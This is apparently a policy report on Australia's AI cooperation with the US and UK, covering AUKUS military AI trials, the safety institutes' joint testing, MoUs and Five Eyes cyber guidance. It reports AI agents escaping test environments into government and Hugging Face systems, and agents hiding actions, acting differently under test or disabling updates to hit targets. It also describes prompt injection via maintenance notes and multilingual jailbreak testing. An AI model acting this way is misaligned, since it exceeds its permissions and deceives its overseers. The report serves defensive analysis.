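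Most of Pillar II's money and publicity has since gone to undersea projects. In late 2025, more than 200 people tested about 30 new capabilities off Australia's east coast during the Maritime Big Play exercise series. In May 2026, the ministers announced Pillar II's first "signature project", which will develop payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed underwater vehicles. The Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026) gives 2027 as the start of delivery. Britain promised more than £150 million for the project.

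*AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the next large exercise took place off southern California in October 2026, with both autonomous and crewed systems. Australia planned to bring some of its new payloads, which fit into uncrewed vessels such as Ghost Shark, an underwater vehicle that the American company Anduril makes in New South Wales.

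AI is part of this undersea work because underwater vehicles must operate largely on their own when communication is difficult. But the signature project is for sensors, weapons and other payloads. The partners have announced no equivalent project for the AI models they tested at Upavon and Project Convergence.

Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that Britain and the United States are setting up a partnership on military AI and autonomy. It brings together the British Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to develop trusted systems that can work together. Its purpose is close to RAAIT's, but it does not include Australia. The partnership may run alongside AUKUS rather than replace it, but it shows that the United States has other ways to do this work.

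### Trials and fielded equipment

Critics have long complained that Pillar II moves slowly. In Australian Defence Ministers' *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026), British defence secretary John Healey agreed, saying that for too long the partners had "talked too much and delivered too little", but he added that the three current governments had changed this. Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister, said there was "real money" behind the signature project and promised that forces would have the first equipment in 2027.

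Bryce Barros, a defence fellow at ASPI, argued in December 2026 that a successful experiment does not by itself equip soldiers, because someone still has to decide to develop the technology further, buy it and introduce it. He would start with a military problem that all three countries share, check whether existing equipment or better coordination could solve it, and run experiments only on what remains. He would judge Pillar II by performance against agreed requirements and by the time from an agreed need to first use, not by the number of demonstrations. Edel (2026), in *AUKUS Turns Five*, takes a similar view of the whole pact, comparing it to scaffolding that has yet to prove it can carry weight.

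Ghost Shark, an uncrewed undersea vehicle, is the Australian government's best example of AUKUS producing equipment. Australian Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026) describes the vehicles leaving the factory for the navy "at an increasing rate", as part of an investment of up to A$5.8 billion over ten years in uncrewed undersea warfare. But Australia is buying them through its own national programme, which has set aside A$1.7 billion for them. Pillar II contributes to payloads and joint testing, so Ghost Shark is only partial evidence that the pact itself delivers.

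Barros's criticism looks largely right for AI. In December 2023 the ministers announced that they would bring RAAIT technology into national programmes in 2024. In August 2024 the British government still said this would happen once the technology was "proven", and in March 2026 the partners were still testing AI-enabled drones on Salisbury Plain. Armed forces sometimes introduce software without announcing it, so more may be in use than the public record shows. Still, the plug-in and the submarine-hunting algorithms are modest results for three years of joint trials.

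Slow fielding is sometimes justified, however. If TORVICE had shown that a vehicle became dangerous when it lost track of its position, delaying it would have been right. The programme would still have scored worse on time to first use, which is a reason to give at least as much weight to Barros's other measure, demonstrated performance.

### Does this reduce AI risk?

Testing the robustness of military AI can reduce one kind of AI risk, accidents. An autonomous vehicle that misreads its position or loses contact with its operators could injure its own side or civilians, and it is much better to discover such faults with unarmed vehicles on a training area. TORVICE went further in this direction than most of the university projects the two countries jointly fund, because its scientists deliberately tried to make the systems fail. Their interest in keeping vehicles connected also supports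 human control, since an operator can't easily stop a vehicle that has lost contact.

The same research makes autonomous weapons more useful, and therefore more likely to be used. A vehicle that completes its mission despite interference is more reliable for its owner and harder for anyone else to stop. The partners have described tests of whether machines keep operating under attack, but have reported no comparable tests of whether machines reliably stop when told to. Results from such tests would be more useful for judging safety and easier to share with civilian researchers, who can learn little from trials without published data.

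At Project Convergence, a person approved each simulated strike, but the partners also wanted to shorten the time between detecting a target and responding to it. As the rest of the system gets faster, human approval accounts for a larger share of the delay, which adds pressure to reduce human oversight. The trials have little bearing on the risks of frontier AI because they involved specialised systems for detecting objects and controlling vehicles.

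Both governments have made commitments on responsible military AI, but these are mostly general. The AUKUS partners promise to follow international law and to keep "context-appropriate meaningful human control" over their systems, a phrase that leaves them to decide what each context requires. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires Australia to review the legality of new weapons. The United States never joined that treaty but conducts such reviews under its own policy. A Pentagon directive revised in January 2023 called for autonomous weapons to allow commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

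The most detailed commitment the two countries share is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and Australia later endorsed. It has no legal force, but it calls on states to test systems rigorously throughout their lives, to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, and to ensure that systems which keep learning after deployment do not lose critical safety features. The last provision applies directly to models that engineers retrain in flight, because the model in use at the end of a mission is not the one they tested beforehand. The Australian and British accounts of Upavon and Project Convergence present such retraining as an achievement but do not explain how anyone checked the new models before the drones used them.

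## Testing advanced AI models

CAISI and Australia's AI Safety Institute, the two governments' civilian testing bodies, have no public agreement with each other. They deal with each other mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members compare ways of testing AI and have published three joint exercises. American testers took part in the first exercise, and Australian testers in the second and third. Between March and May 2026, Australia signed memorandums of understanding with Canada, the American company Anthropic and the United Kingdom, all covering work on AI safety.

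### The International Network

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They include every Five Eyes country except New Zealand. The network aims to improve testing methods so that one government can interpret another's results. It doesn't license models and can't keep one off the market.

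| Exercise | What the members tested | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One open model on mathematics, reading and 14 languages | Joint leader | Not a named tester |
| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Not listed | Took part |
| July 2025 | AI agents: data leaks, fraud and cyber security | Not listed | Took part |

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in October and November 2024. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from the American company Meta, with three public sets of questions. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model invents an answer. MMMLU covers 14 languages. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network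 of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) says the first two were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but the institutes mainly wanted to practise testing together. Other members of the network gave input, so Australia may have commented on the plans or results.

Only the American team ran the language test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, which have little text for a model to learn from. But the team supplied its worked examples in English even when the questions were in other languages, so the test itself may have caused part of the gap.

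The second exercise tested AI models' safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia contributed with help from researchers at Data61, CSIRO's digital research arm, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The network's report on the exercise describes tests of two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Swahili and Telugu. The testers used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. Both people and another AI model marked the answers.

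The models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the AI marker was less reliable in some languages. This matters in Australia, where Mandarin and Cantonese are among the most common languages spoken at home after English. A regulator that tested a chatbot only in English could overestimate how well its safeguards work for the many Australians who speak other languages.

The third exercise, which the network published in July 2025 at a meeting in Vancouver, dealt with agents. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes these as AI systems that plan a course of action, use tools and carry out tasks. The same nine members took part. The full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), has one part on leaks of sensitive information and fraud and another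 on cyber security. Three members, including the European Union's AI Office, ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

The testers ran open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. Like the pilot, the exercise was mainly about method, and the UK AI Security Institute says the goal was to build common good practice for testing agents. The testers also observed that agents can mishandle sensitive data during routine work, even with no attacker involved. For instance, an agent summarising a customer's file for an employee may include a medical detail that the employee has no reason to see.

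### The American role since 2025

It is unclear why the United States stopped testing alongside the others. The results of the second exercise came out three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, and those of the third came out a month after the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI. New priorities and a loss of staff are both plausible reasons.

The United States stayed in the network, though. CAISI hosted the members and several companies in San Diego in December 2025, and in February 2026 the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations, in which software runs and marks the test. NIST says the consensus reflects much of CAISI's own work, including a draft guide CAISI had recently released for public comment. CAISI therefore seems to have moved from joint tests towards shaping the methods that all the members use, which costs less and probably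 has more lasting influence.

CAISI openly seeks that influence. NIST says the centre's aim in the network is to promote technical practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The centre's current mandate goes further and includes ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI standards", in NIST's words. Australia's institute also has instructions to shape international governance in Australia's interests. The two aims rarely conflict over how to score a mathematics test, but are more likely to when the members discuss which risks to test for or whether a bad result should have legal consequences.

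"SI" stands for "super intelligence", as in the centre's new name. Giella reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) that a September 2026 executive order made this the official term for AI. AI developers usually reserve it for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The change complicates joint work on definitions because an American document on "SI systems" may now describe an ordinary chatbot.

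### Why laboratories get different scores

The November 2024 pilot is the clearest public example of testers getting different results from the same model and the same questions.

| Team | GSM8K (mathematics), accuracy | SQuAD2.0 (reading), F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2%, at first 89.9% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

All three teams ran GSM8K in nearly the same way. They showed the model eight solved problems, gave it a new one and asked it to reason step by step. Software stopped the model once it had written a set amount of text, searched the text for the final answer and checked whether it exactly matched the correct number. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 percentage points lower.

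The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that the differences came from the length limit and how the software extracted answers. If the limit is too low, the software cuts the model off before it reaches its answer. If the extraction rule is too strict, a correct answer in an unexpected format counts as wrong. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the teams fixed the code.

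That correction cut the model's measured error rate from 10.1% to 3.8%, though the change looks small when expressed as accuracy. More than 60% of the apparent errors had come from flaws in the test. The uncorrected result would have badly misled a regulator who wanted to know how often the model fails.

A gap of 1.6 points remained between the British and American scores. The published margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points match one standard error for GSM8K's 1,319 questions. Combined, they make the gap about two standard errors wide, which is on the border of what chance could explain. The British team also seems to have used different worked examples, which may explain part of the gap.

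The reading test is more instructive because nobody had made a mistake. Its F1 score combines precision (P), the share of words in the model's answer that belong to the correct one, with recall (R), the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct answer is "Sydney Harbour Bridge" and the model writes "Harbour Bridge", precision is 1, recall is two thirds and F1 is 0.8. The test score is the average F1 over all the questions, scaled to be out of 100.

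The British team gave basic instructions with no examples, and the Singaporean team gave basic instructions with four. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time refining detailed instructions for this test, and got a score 9.4 points higher than the British team's. All three scores are correct, but they measure slightly different things. The British score is closer to what a casual user would get, while the American score is closer to what someone would get after working on the instructions.

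For dangerous abilities, the score a model reaches after testers refine their prompts matters more than its score with casual prompts, because an attacker will keep rewriting a prompt until it works. A test with little prompting effort would make the model look safer than it is. For everyday reliability, the casual user's experience may be the better guide. A government that receives a score from an ally also needs the prompts, limits and marking rules to interpret it. The pilot's testers suggested that teams register their methods before testing and report a range of scores for different prompting strategies.

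Australia has good reason to keep some testers of its own, even though its partners have far more. Somebody in Canberra has to be able to read the transcripts, rerun part of a test and notice when the marking software has failed.

### Agreements with Canada, Anthropic and the United Kingdom

Australia signed its three MoUs within twelve weeks. None creates a legal duty to share anything or commits the parties to test a particular model together.

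| | Canada, 5 March 2026 | Anthropic, 1 April 2026 | United Kingdom, 25 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Risks, methods, tools and evaluations; no classified material | Technical exchanges on capabilities and risks; economic data | Emerging capabilities and risks; good testing practice |
| Joint research | Measurement, safeguards and AI-generated content | Anthropic will "explore" work with Australian institutions | Ways to measure, test and manage risks |
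| Evaluations | Joint projects on testing tools and methods | Not in the text, but in Anthropic's own account | Shared practice and support for the network |
| Staff exchange | Yes, including non-governmental bodies | None | Possible, by the British account |

The agreement with Canada is the most detailed. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) gave each side 30 days to name its responsible officials and 180 days to help write a joint workplan. If the memorandum took effect on the day Australia published it, the plan was due on 1 September 2026. Each government pays its own costs and can leave with six months' notice. The department notes that the two countries had already led the network's work on the risks of AI-generated content.

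The Canadian MoU bans classified material. The two institutes can use it to exchange a method for testing whether a model writes malicious code, but not to discuss which hostile group has been using such a model if that knowledge comes from secret intelligence. Canada and Australia can still share that knowledge through Five Eyes, though their intelligence agencies would have to handle it.

Australia has published less about the British agreement. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists shared information, joint research and support for the International Network, but does not mention staff exchanges. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the agreement will "open the door" to such exchanges. It also emphasises cyber attacks more, which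 the two institutes will track together.

This is probably the most valuable of the three for Australia. The British institute has been testing models since 2023, but the Australian one was still being set up when ministers signed. A few months with an experienced British team could teach an Australian tester things that no published guide covers, such as how much effort to spend on prompts before concluding that a model lacks an ability. Neither account gives a number of places or a date.

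Britain and Canada later went a little further with each other when they renewed their own partnership in October 2026. They agreed to explore "coordinated evaluations" and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Australia could ask for the same wording when it next revises its agreements with either country.

### Anthropic and other American developers

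The Anthropic MoU is between the Australian government and an American company, and the American government is not a party to it. Industry minister Tim Ayres and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) covers more than safety. Anthropic will use its Economic Index, which tracks how people use its Claude models, to study the effects of AI on mining and other natural resources, farming, health care and finance. It will also follow the government's expectations for data centres and look for ways to support start-ups, training and the public service.

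The brief safety terms provide for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies including the AI Safety Institute, to build a shared understanding of what new models can do and what risks they carry. Anthropic was more specific. According to GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026), the company said it would share findings on capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety and security evaluations, and compared this with its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes. The signed text doesn't mention joint evaluations, the part that matters most to testers, so Australia is relying on the company's public statement for them.

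Even the signed terms are unenforceable, since the parties agreed that the MoU is "not intended to have legal effect". It sets no deadline for sharing a finding and doesn't require Anthropic to show the institute a model before release. It also doesn't guarantee Australians continued access to Anthropic's models. In June 2026, less than three months after the signing, the company suspended two models after an American government directive. The MoU gives Anthropic no advantage in government purchasing, grants or regulation. That protects Australia's freedom to regulate the company, but it leaves Anthropic with few commercial reasons to do more than the text requires.

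At the same time, Anthropic announced A$3 million in credits for using Claude. They went to two universities, Curtin and the Australian National University, and two medical research bodies, the Garvan Institute and Murdoch Children's Research Institute, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic signs MoU with federal government to collaborate on AI*. Their face value equals 40% of the AI Safety Institute's annual budget, but they pay only for the use of Anthropic's own product and can't pay salaries, and the company awarded them through its AI for Science programme. The credits should help Australian scientists and may attract some of them to Claude, but they add little to the country's ability to test AI.

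The agreement also connects Australia to a company in a legal dispute with the American government. When Anthropic signed, it was suing the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. An American appeals court upheld the label in September 2026. The dispute doesn't prevent Anthropic from working with Australian testers, but Australia can't assume that good relations with an American developer will bring good relations with the American government, or the other way round.

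Merchant compares the MoU unfavourably with those the United Kingdom has signed with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, each of which commits the company to putting AI to use in the British government. She called Anthropic's MoU Australia's first with an AI developer, and by August 2026 the government had also signed one with Microsoft, which deals more with investment and data centres than with testing. Australia's AI Safety Institute's *About us* page refers to MoUs with "frontier AI labs" in the plural, which may mean that more have followed or may be loose wording. No text of an Australian MoU with OpenAI or Google has been found.

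Testing an AI model can itself cause harm if the model can reach the open internet. In June 2026, OpenAI's models entered Australian government websites without permission during internal training and evaluation, as the company admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). One of the sites was a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, according to McGuirk's *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

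An MoU like Anthropic's would not have obliged OpenAI to report any sooner. The government's inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, recommends closer voluntary ties, such as placing Australian officials inside AI companies and working with an Australian taskforce that OpenAI has set up. It also recommends that the government consider compulsory reporting within a fixed time. The ministers accepted both recommendations. That combination seems right, because secondments would help officials understand the reports, but companies have reasons to delay reporting bad news unless the law sets a deadline.

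### Dealing with CAISI without an agreement

Searches up to early December 2026 found no direct agreement between CAISI and the Australian institute. The Australian institute's list of partnerships includes the network, MoUs like the one with Anthropic, and various Australian agencies, but nothing with CAISI. NIST's list of CAISI news includes joint tests with the British institute in 2024 and 2026, but none with Australia. A confidential agreement could exist, although governments normally announce such agreements, and Australia announced its other three.

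CAISI can test models that Australia can't. American developers have signed agreements that let it examine their models before release, and NIST says it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on models that were still unreleased. Australia has no known right to see the results. If CAISI found that an unreleased model was unusually good at breaking into hospital networks, Australia would depend on the US government or the developer to warn it.

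The International Network is the main regular channel between the two institutes. Because all ten members are present, it suits discussion of methods better than warnings about a particular model. Australian officials, like anyone else, can also comment on the centre's draft guides. One draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027, covers tests of "uplift", meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do something, such as planning an attack. Another recent American document sets out how developers should prepare for incidents during training and evaluation. Such incidents would make a sensible first topic for direct work between the two institutes, because the Medicare portal breach gave Australia more first-hand experience of them than most governments have.

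Some information may reach Australia through the British institute, which tests models jointly with CAISI and now has an agreement with the Australian institute. But the British institute would probably need American permission to pass on anything it learned in confidence. For urgent or classified warnings, the intelligence agencies are the better route. ASD already works closely with its American counterparts and issues cyber security advice jointly with them. But this route depends on ASD recognising that a secret report about a model matters to civilian testers, and then finding a version they are allowed to read.

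Some contacts are informal. In May 2026, the United States Studies Centre and two Australian government departments held a "Track 1.5" dialogue on AI in Canberra, a format in which officials and outside experts talk without negotiating. The centre published the themes in *Shaping the future of AI*. Such meetings help people get to know each other but don't give anyone access to a model.

The unfinished Technology Prosperity Deal is the obvious place for a formal link between the institutes. Merchant wants the deal to name national security evaluations as a shared priority. Even one clause giving each institute a contact for urgent findings would improve on the present arrangement. However, CAISI's loss of directors and the planned move of its senior staff to the White House make it hard to know who its contact would be.

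### What the money buys

Merchant estimated in August 2026 that Australia's institute has about A$7.5 million a year. The British institute has £66 million, or about A$132 million, nearly 18 times as much. Canada's has about A$11 million. BABL AI's *Australian Government Publishes Interim Response on AI* puts the Australian institute's total funding at A$29.9 million, which would last about four years at A$7.5 million a year.

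As a rough guide, if a technical specialist costs A$250,000 a year including overheads, A$7.5 million pays for 30 people and leaves nothing for computing, travel or outside research. Spending a third of the money on those things would leave enough for 20. On the same assumption, the British budget could pay for more than 500 people. Twenty specialists could take part in network exercises, test a few open models in depth and advise regulators when something goes wrong, but they could not test every important release for cyber, biological and chemical risks while also studying how chatbots affect children.

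The institute has also bought research from others. According to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026), the institute's first publication, released in August 2026, was a study by the Gradient Institute, an independent Australian research body, on the risks that arise when AI agents from different organisations interact. Buying research is a cheap way to cover a neglected subject, but it builds less of the skill that officials need when a company reports an incident than doing the work inside government.

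The *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report* from Minderoo, an Australian philanthropic foundation, records that participants in a discussion it hosted thought the institute needed more money to match the size and urgency of its task. They are probably right, but the American centre has completed its 40-odd evaluations on US$10 million a year (roughly A$14 million), partly because developers give it access to their unreleased models and other American agencies lend their expertise. Better access might help Australia more than a modest increase in staff.

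### A broad institute or a specialist one

The Australian institute's official job includes testing models, advising agencies, and watching for harm to families, communities and businesses. In its National AI Plan, the government also expects the institute to give existing regulators independent advice that helps them make AI companies obey Australian law, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*.

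Merchant would cut most of this. She argues that ordinary model testing is no longer scarce, since ten governments have joined the network and British companies that check AI systems earned about £1 billion in 2024. The United States therefore has little reason to cooperate with a small Australian institute that repeats their work. Classified testing is still scarce because it requires security clearances and intelligence ties that a country can't get with money alone.

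Merchant therefore wants the institute to concentrate on national security evaluations that draw on intelligence about what adversaries can do. Australia would bring together the Five Eyes members of the network to test the cyber risks of major open models, agree on the threat and combine their technical results with secret intelligence. It would contribute its knowledge of China and Southeast Asia and ASD's cyber skills. She thinks Australia must act soon, before the United States decides to do this itself or another ally takes the role.

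The plan makes economic sense, but it depends heavily on American demand. The British institute has the same intelligence ties, much more money and a record of joint tests with CAISI. Washington may see no need for a second partner, or it may want Australian intelligence without giving the Australian institute a role. Merchant's evidence shows that few countries could do this work, but not that the United States would trade something for it.

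Regulators would also be worse off. The Office of AI, which Merchant expects to take over the wider tasks, coordinates policy and writes standards but was not set up to examine models. A privacy or consumer regulator with a technical question would therefore have to hire its own specialists or pay consultants. Regulators would also find secret results hard to use as evidence, because they can't easily fine a company over a test that neither the company nor a court may see.

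The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* suggests that Australia instead specialise in helping to check whether countries keep their promises about AI, much as inspectors do for nuclear weapons. This would fit poorly with Merchant's plan, because a verifier has to be acceptable to both sides, and China would have good reason to distrust an institute whose main work was assessing Chinese capabilities for Five Eyes.

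Events have since pushed the institute toward both civilian and security work. After the inquiry into the OpenAI incident, the government announced an AI safety regulator, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that new models should be tested independently. The institute would do that testing in Australia, which makes its civilian role larger. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the inquiry also wanted the institute to work more closely with the cyber agencies, which is part of what Merchant proposed.

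Cyber testing is the best place for Australia to start. A team that can tell whether an agent will escape its test environment and break into someone else's website would be useful to both the new regulator and Five Eyes partners, and it could do much of the work on open models without anyone's permission. Testing whether models can help make biological or chemical weapons needs rarer expertise and tighter secrecy, so Australia could reasonably leave most of it to the British and American institutes, provided it can get the results.

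## Joint security advice from the cyber agencies

ASD and the American cyber agencies write joint advice on AI security, usually with their Five Eyes counterparts. The series started in 2023 with general principles for building AI systems securely and now covers AI in industrial plants and AI agents. The advice is voluntary and public, so a water utility in Ohio and one in Queensland can work from the same document.

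### Who leads and who signs

One or two agencies lead each document, and the others join as co-authors. The agencies sometimes name the leader. CISA (2024) announced *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, on using AI systems securely, as guidance led by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the part of ASD that advises the public. The newest joint guide, on AI agents, does not name a leader, but ASD almost certainly led it. ASD is listed as the first author, the Australian government holds the copyright, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* states that the Canadian agency joined ASD in releasing it.

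| Date | Document | Lead | American signatories | Signatories outside Five Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* | ASD | CISA, FBI, NSA | Germany, Israel and Japan, among others |
| December 2025 | Principles for AI in industrial control systems | CISA and ASD | CISA, FBI, NSA | Germany, Netherlands |
| May 2026 | *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Apparently ASD | CISA, NSA | None |
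| June 2026 | Agency heads' statement on AI and cyber risk | None named | CISA, NSA | None |

(In the table, CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and NSA the National Security Agency.)

The FBI signed the first two documents but neither of the 2026 ones. The agencies have not explained why. The subject may explain it, since the guide to AI agents is mostly about system design and the FBI investigates crimes.

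American agencies don't co-sign all of ASD's guidance. In May 2026 ASD also published a guide to using AI in cyber defence. *ASD’s new AI guidance is your first look at life* (Markowski, 2026), a blog post for an IT company, lists the Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies as co-signers, but no American agency.

None of these documents creates a legal duty. The guide to agents has a disclaimer that describes it as general material, not legal advice, and excludes liability for losses. *Australia’s spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets* (Martin, 2026) reports that ASD tells companies it "is not a regulator". That is partly deliberate, because ASD wants companies to report attacks to it without fear of a fine.

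The advice has more force when a body with power over the reader repeats it. In May 2026 Australia's Department of Home Affairs issued an advisory on frontier AI that directed government agencies to ASD's existing security frameworks, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Government bodies and regulators sound warnings on developments in Artificial Intelligence* describes an open letter to industry in which ASIC, the corporate regulator, repeated ASD's warnings. A company faces no direct penalty for ignoring ASD, but if it then suffers a breach, it may find it harder to persuade ASIC that it took reasonable care.

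### From general principles to industrial plants

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA produced the first document, *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, in November 2023. It covers the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems. In April 2024 the NSA added a guide to deploying AI systems, and in May 2025 it added another on AI data security. Data needs its own guide because someone who corrupts a model's training data can change how the model behaves without tampering with the model itself.

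On 3 December 2025, CISA released *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which it wrote with ASD. The document covers "operational technology", the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and traffic lights. WaterISAC, a security information service for American water utilities, shared the guidance with its members the next day in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025).

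Its firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. The agencies are more relaxed about older kinds of machine learning that predict when a part will fail, and they work through a fictional case in which AI monitors an industrial generator. The owner wants 30 days' warning of a failure, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. False alarms must also be rare, and collecting the data must not use more than 80% of the network's capacity. Setting such targets beforehand gives the owner a reason to abandon the project if a simpler tool would do as well.

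The agencies also warn plant owners that foreign suppliers may have to obey their own governments, even against the customer's interests. American officials presumably had China in mind, but an Australian utility that buys an American model faces the same risk, as the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models showed.

### What the agencies recommend for agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is the most recent joint document on agents. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest first asking whether the task needs doing, since dropping a pointless process is safer than automating it.

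Much of the guide is about permissions. In one scenario, a company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it wide access to email, contracts and payments. An attacker breaks into a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few rights gets a more privileged program to act for them.

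The main recommendations are these:

- **Identity.** Each agent has its own cryptographic identity, and the organisation keeps a register of agents and blocks any that are not on it.
- **Access.** An agent gets the least access its task requires, with credentials that expire when the job ends. The system checks permission at every request, because a check made only at start-up goes out of date.
- **Approval.** People decide in advance which actions need human approval. The agent never makes that decision.
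- **Records.** The organisation logs what the agent read, which tools it used and what it did, and the agent cannot write to the logs.
- **Gradual release.** An agent starts with little freedom and gets more only if it performs well, and staff can always return to an earlier version.

The guide also covers problems that AI safety researchers study. An agent told to keep a server running might switch off security updates to avoid restarts, which would meet its target but leave the server less secure. Agents may also conceal what they have done or behave differently when they detect a test, which makes a good test result weak evidence of how they will behave in use. The agencies therefore want limits that hold even if an agent misbehaves. For example, an agent without write access to a pump can't change the pump's settings.

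### A water utility's maintenance agent

Suppose a water utility wants an agent to read its maintenance records and propose changes to pump settings. The December 2025 and May 2026 documents together suggest an arrangement like this:

| What the agent might do | Access | Who approves | What the utility logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and summarise records | Read-only, on a copy outside the control network | Managers approve the task once | Records opened, tools used, summary produced |
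| Propose a new pump pressure | Can add to a list of proposals | An engineer reviews each one | Proposal, supporting records, engineer's name and decision |
| Change the pressure | None | The engineer makes the change in the existing control system | Old and new settings, time, result |
| Delete a log | None | A person reviews any request | The attempt |

The copy of the records is the most important part of the design. The plant's network sends data out to the agent, which has no standing connection back in. An attacker who takes over the agent can then read maintenance history and make bad suggestions, but cannot reach the pumps through it. The agencies rate network diagrams and safety documents as highly valuable to attackers, so the utility should leave these out of the copy unless the agent needs them.

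Suppose the agent reports that pump 7 is vibrating and proposes cutting its pressure by 10%. The engineer should check the proposal herself rather than approve it on the agent's explanation alone. She could check a separate vibration sensor, open the records the agent relied on, and consider whether the lower pressure would leave a hospital short of water. If the proposal is sound, she enters the new setting herself. If the change turns out badly, the plant returns to its ordinary automatic controls or to manual operation.

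An attacker could use the maintenance records to manipulate the agent. Contractors write notes in them, and a note could contain text that the agent treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Filters catch some of these attempts, but the agencies describe input controls as only a partial defence. The second defence is the engineer's check, which works only if she has time for it. She can look at three proposals a day properly, but with 80 she will probably start approving them by habit. CISA and its partners warn about a similar problem with false alarms, which tire and distract operators. The utility would need to limit the number of proposals, or track how often engineers reject them to see whether they are really checking.

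Under this arrangement, the agent saves less labour than its seller probably promised. That seems acceptable for a public water supply, but a company using an agent to sort job advertisements could reasonably use much less strict safeguards.

### ASD's own notices

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) publishes its own, faster advice between the joint documents. Digital Policy Alert's *Signals Directorate published updated guidance on AI model harnesses' impact* (2026) dates three ASD notices on frontier models to 9 April, 30 April and 13 July 2026. On 6 July, ASD also issued *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), which warns that attackers may use AI to turn a newly found flaw into a working attack within hours. It asks large organisations to make one executive accountable for that risk.

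On 24 July, Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice on agentic AI in cyber defence. The notice followed a test in which OpenAI's models left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform used by AI researchers. The agency concluded that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders but could also exceed their instructions in ways their owners didn't expect. It repeated most of the joint guide's recommendations and stressed that staff need a way to interrupt an agent while it is working.

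ASD's request that organisations make sure their agents have "strong model alignment" is hard to meet. The term means that the model reliably pursues what its users and developers intend. A water utility can restrict an agent's access, but it can't inspect or retrain an American company's model. Only the developer can do much about alignment, though a government testing body can perhaps check the result.

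When ASD wrote its notice advising Australians on the lessons of an overseas incident, OpenAI had not yet reported its models' June intrusion into Australian government websites. Neither joint guidance nor Five Eyes membership gave ASD that information, because a private company held it.

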